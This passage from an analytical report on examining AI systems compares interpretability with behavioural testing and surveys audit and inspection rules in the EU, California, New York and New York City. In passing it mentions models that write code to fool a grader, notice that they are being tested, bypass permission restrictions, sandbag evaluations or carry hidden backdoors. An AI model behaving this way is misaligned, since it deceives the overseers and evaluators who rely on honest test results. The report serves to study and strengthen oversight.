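The experiment could include only behaviours whose causes the researchers could check by running the model again, and most of these were simple. Interpretability tools may be more useful for studying a model that writes code to fool a grader, or for detecting that a model suspects it is being tested. They can also provide evidence about internal states that no other method can. But developers sometimes make claims that imply predictions about behaviour. If a developer reports that its model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", readers will assume that the model would not have bypassed a restriction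 it considered legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues regard evidence from interpretability tools as only suggestive for such claims, and recommend confirming the claims by changing the prompt or the activations.

This fits part of Bordt and colleagues' argument. Someone has to run the model to check an explanation, whether it comes from a bank or from a tool that reads activations. The evidence also supports the claim that understanding can guide a search, since interpretability tools sometimes gave investigators a lead that chatting with the model had not. It doesn't show that these tools are generally the best source of leads.

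### Validation in place of explanation

If explanations are hard to get and harder to check, regulators could ask for evidence that a system works. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) propose making validation a central part of regulation. Validation means testing whether outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They sort systems by validity and explainability. A diagnostic tool that gives accurate results for unknown reasons is valid but opaque, and they think it can still deserve trust. A system that gives clear reasons but hasn't passed enough tests may be useful for research but is unsuitable for important decisions. They also cite evidence that a misleading explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more.

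Kroll similarly thinks that careful validation and experiments do more to make software understandable than detailed accounts of how it works. But Kroll also thinks a model can be accurate without being valid. A credit model might learn that well-dressed people repay their loans more often. Kroll would reject the model even if the correlation were strong, because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and applicants could easily borrow a suit. To discover that a model relies on clothing, an examiner would have to vary the clothes in otherwise identical applications or read the list of inputs, because an accuracy score alone would not reveal it.

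A good average can hide other faults. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right for 95.5% of 9,800 patients from one group and 70% of 200 patients from another. The company could truthfully publish an overall accuracy of 95%, and outsiders would not know about the lower accuracy for the smaller group unless someone could choose a different question and test it.

Validation can replace explanation for some purposes, but only if outsiders can carry it out or check it. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel call for independent bodies to evaluate high-risk systems before and after release. They warn companies against using validation as an excuse for opacity, and would require explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit is significant.

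### What each purpose needs

| Purpose | What examinability contributes | What interpretability contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | Queries and records that the examiner chooses | Leads, especially when nobody can guess what triggers the fault |
| Proving it | A test that others can repeat, and permission to report it | Supporting evidence |
| Explaining it | Queries that change one thing at a time, and documents that show people's reasons | An account of what happens inside the model |
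| Fixing it | A new test of the repaired system | Help in finding what to change |

To prove a fault to a court or regulator, an examiner usually needs to show what the system did. If a lender is given hundreds of pairs of applications that differ in only one detail, and each time approves one and refuses the other, it can't defend itself by saying that nobody knows how its network works. An examiner who relied only on the network's activations would first have to persuade the court that their method of interpreting them is accurate. The exception is a claim about the model's internals, such as that it contains a backdoor nobody has yet triggered, though even then it would be better proof to find the trigger and show what it does.

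"Explaining" can mean accounting for people's decisions or for a model's output, and these require different evidence. Documents and interviews can show why a bank chose a limit of 20%. Examiners can change a language model's prompt to see what affects its answer, but this doesn't show the steps the model took to reach it. Finding those steps requires interpretability, and current tools often can't give a reliable account of them.

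Developers can sometimes fix a fault without understanding it. In the sandbagging contest, training on a single correct answer restored the models' full ability, although the team couldn't reliably tell which models had been sandbagging. The 2017 test of commercial face APIs could not show why they misclassified so many darker-skinned women, but all three companies released new versions with smaller gaps in error rates between groups. Outsiders measured the improvement by running the test again.

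## The right to examine, and what follows from a finding

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all improved their face APIs after outsiders tested them in 2017, though no law required it. Other examiners may not get that result, because they may have no right to test a system, the company may dispute their findings, or the people who believe them may have no power to order a change.

Facebook's civil rights audit shows what can happen when nobody has that power. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company commissioned the audit in 2018 from Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. Their final report in July 2020 described some of Facebook's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* says the auditors had the necessary independence, but points out that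 nothing could make Facebook act on their report. Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted. In Bovens's terms, Facebook gave an account and heard a judgement, but faced few consequences beyond bad publicity.

### Inspection powers in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities three sets of powers to examine AI. *Article 74* covers high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and lending, and *Article 92* covers general-purpose models. The third set, which the EU added when it amended the Act in July 2026, covers companies that sell a system built on their own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and AI in the largest platforms and search engines.

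| What the powers cover | Who may examine | Route | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems (Article 74) | National authorities; for a bank, usually its financial supervisor | Documents, training and test data, and source code as a last resort | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts | The authority, which must protect confidential information |
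| Systems whose provider also develops the model, and AI in the largest platforms (Articles 75 to 75d) | The AI Office, part of the Commission, and experts it appoints | The same, plus visits to company premises and interviews with staff | Since summer 2026, though the dates above apply to high-risk duties | The AI Office, which must publish the decisions that end its proceedings |
| General-purpose models (Article 92) | The AI Office, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints | Anything from an API to the weights | Since 2 August 2026 | The Commission, and the company before any fine |

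Authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have not been enough. A supervisor who suspects that a bank's model treats young applicants unfairly would therefore start with the data. The supervisor loses little by starting there, because training code reveals little about how a finished model behaves.

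Authorities can also test a system without announcing themselves. A 2019 EU product safety regulation lets them acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 lets them do this remotely. The supervisor could apply for loans under invented names and check whether the bank's answers match those it gave in the official test.

The amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. The delay extends an existing exemption to more systems. If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that introduced a credit model in November 2027 could keep it outside these rules for years without changing its design.

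The AI Office's new powers resemble those of a competition authority. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and order the company to keep data or explain its system. The office can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day.

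Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, or when it doesn't have enough information to judge whether the company is complying. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have. It can set a minimum speed for the connection, which would stop a company from stalling an evaluation with rate limits. It can also order the company to switch off any logging of what the examiners do, so the company can't study their questions as Meta reportedly did in Japan.

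These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission says it prefers to hold technical talks with companies first, and plans to use its powers when talks are not enough. It can then fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or ask it to withdraw the model.

National authorities may be less prepared. Member states had until August 2025 to designate them. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported that only a limited number had told the Commission whom to contact. It named eight, three of them provisional.

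Researchers and journalists get no access under these articles unless an authority appoints them as experts, though the Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to platform data. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a company's documents, but only through the national authority. An applicant who is refused a loan can complain to that authority, but it may not investigate.

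### Reports to the state in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. Neither law requires a developer to let outsiders test a model. Developers must publish reports on their new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

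| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
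| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both states considered stricter rules. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that in 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits. In New York, early drafts included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text has neither. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the state also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts.

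According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, a Californian developer's framework must include independent assessments. But the developer chooses the assessors and decides what they see.

Incident reports can be very brief. The copy of the Californian statute at Counsel Stack requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. These details aren't enough to reconstruct an incident. California may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but members of the public can't request them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

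New York may later require more. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write further rules.

The documents that developers publish are still useful to examiners because they contain claims that someone can check. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* notes that SB 53 forbids developers to lie about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their own frameworks. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test for help with biological weapons before every release, then skips the test but says it followed the framework. An employee who knows this can report it with some legal protection, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. An outsider with API access could measure how much the model helps with such weapons,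 but couldn't tell whether the company ran its own test.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City goes further than either state in one respect, because its Local Law 144 requires independent audits. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have an auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

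The auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 21/30, or 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't prohibit them from using the tool afterward, even if the ratio is low. The law also gives applicants and researchers no right to test the tool themselves.

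For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that even auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that sell the tools.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may have been complying, because the law covers only tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't distinguish an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

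Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. If 40 out of 100 employers had poor ratios and none of those 40 published an audit, job applicants would see only good ratios.

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. Braidwood, who runs the compliance company GLACIS, reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and found that 75% of calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations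 at the same companies.

Low fines were probably not the main weakness. An employer pays up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost about $547,000. The city could have made violations much easier to detect by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses a hiring tool and, if so, why the law does or doesn't apply. Without waiting for a complaint, officials could then have found employers that had stayed silent.

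### Findings that hold up

A finding is of little use to a regulator or court if the company can easily cast doubt on it. When American federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence, they consider factors such as whether others can test the method, how often it gives wrong results and whether specialists accept it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) mentions a case against the department store Macy's that failed because the sample was too small.

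Suppose an examiner reports that a bank refuses young applicants more often than older ones. The bank's lawyers may reply that the examiner tested a demonstration version, chose unusual applications or left out runs that went well for the bank. The examiner can answer these objections only with a complete record: every application, every raw decision, the time, the account, the system version and the code that counted the refusals. If the examiner publishes a hash of these files on the day of the test, they can later show that nobody has edited them since. A hash can't show that the examiner included every run, but publishing the test plan in advance makes it harder to leave some out.

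Saved outputs matter most if the bank replaces its model, because nobody can then repeat the test. The AI Office can order a company to keep the data needed for an investigation, but a journalist can't, so they have to save everything during the test.

Readers also need to know how the examiner got the result. Leon Staufer, Mick Yang and colleagues proposed a standard form for this in *Audit Cards* (2025). Most of the existing evaluation reports they reviewed left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest or access to the system. An audit card has six kinds of entry, shown in the table for an invented test of the bank.

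| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | A university team with no funding from the bank |
| Scope | Personal loans under €10,000; age only |
| Method | 5,000 pairs of invented applications, identical except for age |
| Access | Decisions only, through an interface the bank set up for the test |
| Integrity of the process | The team chose the applications; the bank read the report two weeks early but could not change it |
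| Review | A second team repeated 500 of the pairs |

A careful reader would notice that the bank had set up the interface and might have treated the examiners differently from its customers. The card doesn't solve that problem, but it stops the auditors from using a headline figure to hide it. The auditors fill in the card themselves, so it also depends on their honesty.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a report template based on accounting practice, along with interview questions and a rubric for judging how an organisation built its system. They tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The results suggest that people can use the method in quite different organisations, but they don't show that it finds more faults than other methods.

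Before publishing, an examiner should usually let the company reply. The company may know something that changes the result. Anthropic believed it did when it objected that part of a voting test had used its developer interface. But a company can use this stage to delay a report or pressure its authors, so the reply needs a deadline. Under the EU's rules on general-purpose models, a company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission may ignore late replies. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file if they keep it confidential, while the company itself sees a version without other people's secrets.

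Weaker evidence can still be enough to start an investigation. The AI Office needs only reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, so a modest test by a journalist could lead officials to use powers that the journalist lacks.

### Evidence for the people affected

When a system turns someone down, that person usually gets an explanation at most. Stewart argues that people also need "evidentiary rights", because someone told that their risk score was 0.73 still can't check the score or find out what would have changed it.

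Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries, of which 120 were resolved. In 109 of the resolved cases, the challengers had at least some evidence of how the system behaved, and 101 of them succeeded. In the other 11, the challengers had no such evidence, and one succeeded. Detailed explanations made no visible difference. The four challengers who received one but had no other evidence all lost.

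These figures don't show that access to evidence causes challengers to win. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers prefer strong cases and that evidence may be easier to obtain in those cases. The classification makes this problem worse. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims, but being able to make such claims is also a sign of a strong case. The group without evidence had only 11 resolved cases, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. Stewart's counts of unsuccessful cases also differ between passages.

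Stewart also says that challengers in six cases against online platforms had full evidence about the algorithm but lost because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Evidence can't win a claim that the law excludes, but one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, is a poor example because the Supreme Court decided it on other grounds and before the parties had exchanged evidence.

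The main proposal is a right to "counterfactual interrogation". Someone who receives a harmful decision would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system, running the same model that made the decision. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. Changing the graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference on appeal, but would not have to offer the applicant a job.

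This differs from the explanations that Bordt and colleagues criticised, because the applicant chooses what to change. One American jobseeker ran such a test without any special right to do so. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the jobseeker sent the tutoring company iTutorGroup two applications that were identical except for the birth date, and the one with the more recent birth date led to an interview offer. The company settled the Commission's age discrimination case for $365,000 in 2023.

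A limit of 50 queries would not protect simple models, although Stewart thinks it would stop people from mapping a system's boundaries. The test version would return scores as well as decisions, so three well-chosen applications are enough to work out all three numbers in the small credit formula introduced at the start. A large model would be much harder to copy this way. Companies could also cheat by recognising common test changes and suppressing their effect, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced tests.

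European law gives people a right to an explanation of an automated credit check, but no right to test the system. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after such a check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the check had used their personal data. If the credit company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

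### Compulsory access and weak audits

In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) argue that governments should require audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. They imagine an insurer that advertises fair prices while its system charges more in certain parts of town. An auditor confirms the pattern with test applications, then uses the company's data to trace it to old accident records, from a time when more young drivers lived there. An insurer that suspected such a problem would have little reason to invite an auditor. The best argument for requiring audits is that voluntary access favours examiners whose findings a company doesn't fear. A company can also withdraw voluntary access, as Anthropic could with METR's embedded team.

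Companies object to the cost. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimated that a thorough audit of a frontier developer would cost $1 million or more. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, but a shop that buys a hiring tool could not afford it. Auditing the tool's seller once and sharing the result with its customers would be cheaper. The shared result might not hold for every employer, though, because a tool can treat a hospital's applicants differently from a restaurant's.

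The trade-secret objection is more serious when information would reach competitors than when it would reach a regulator. Article 74 deals with the objection fairly well by making source code a last resort and requiring confidentiality. But confidentiality also keeps the public from judging whether the regulator did its job. The amended Act offers a reasonable compromise for the AI Office, which must publish the main content of the decisions that end its proceedings, even when it finds no breach. Article 74 does not require this of national authorities.

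The German Marshall Fund raises a different worry, "audit-washing," in which a poor audit can give a company credit it hasn't earned and excuse the harm the audit was supposed to prevent. For example, under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Google submitted a privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance, although several courts had ruled against its services in the same period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, not an outside standard. The Fund therefore wants every audit to state who conducted it and why, what it covered and what standard it used.

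Requiring audits makes this worse if companies choose and pay their auditors, because a lenient auditor will attract more business. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports a test of one remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Some factories were randomly assigned an auditor who was paid from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Local Law 144 lets employers choose their auditors. Under Article 92, the Commission picks its own experts and checks whether they had contracts with the company or other AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.
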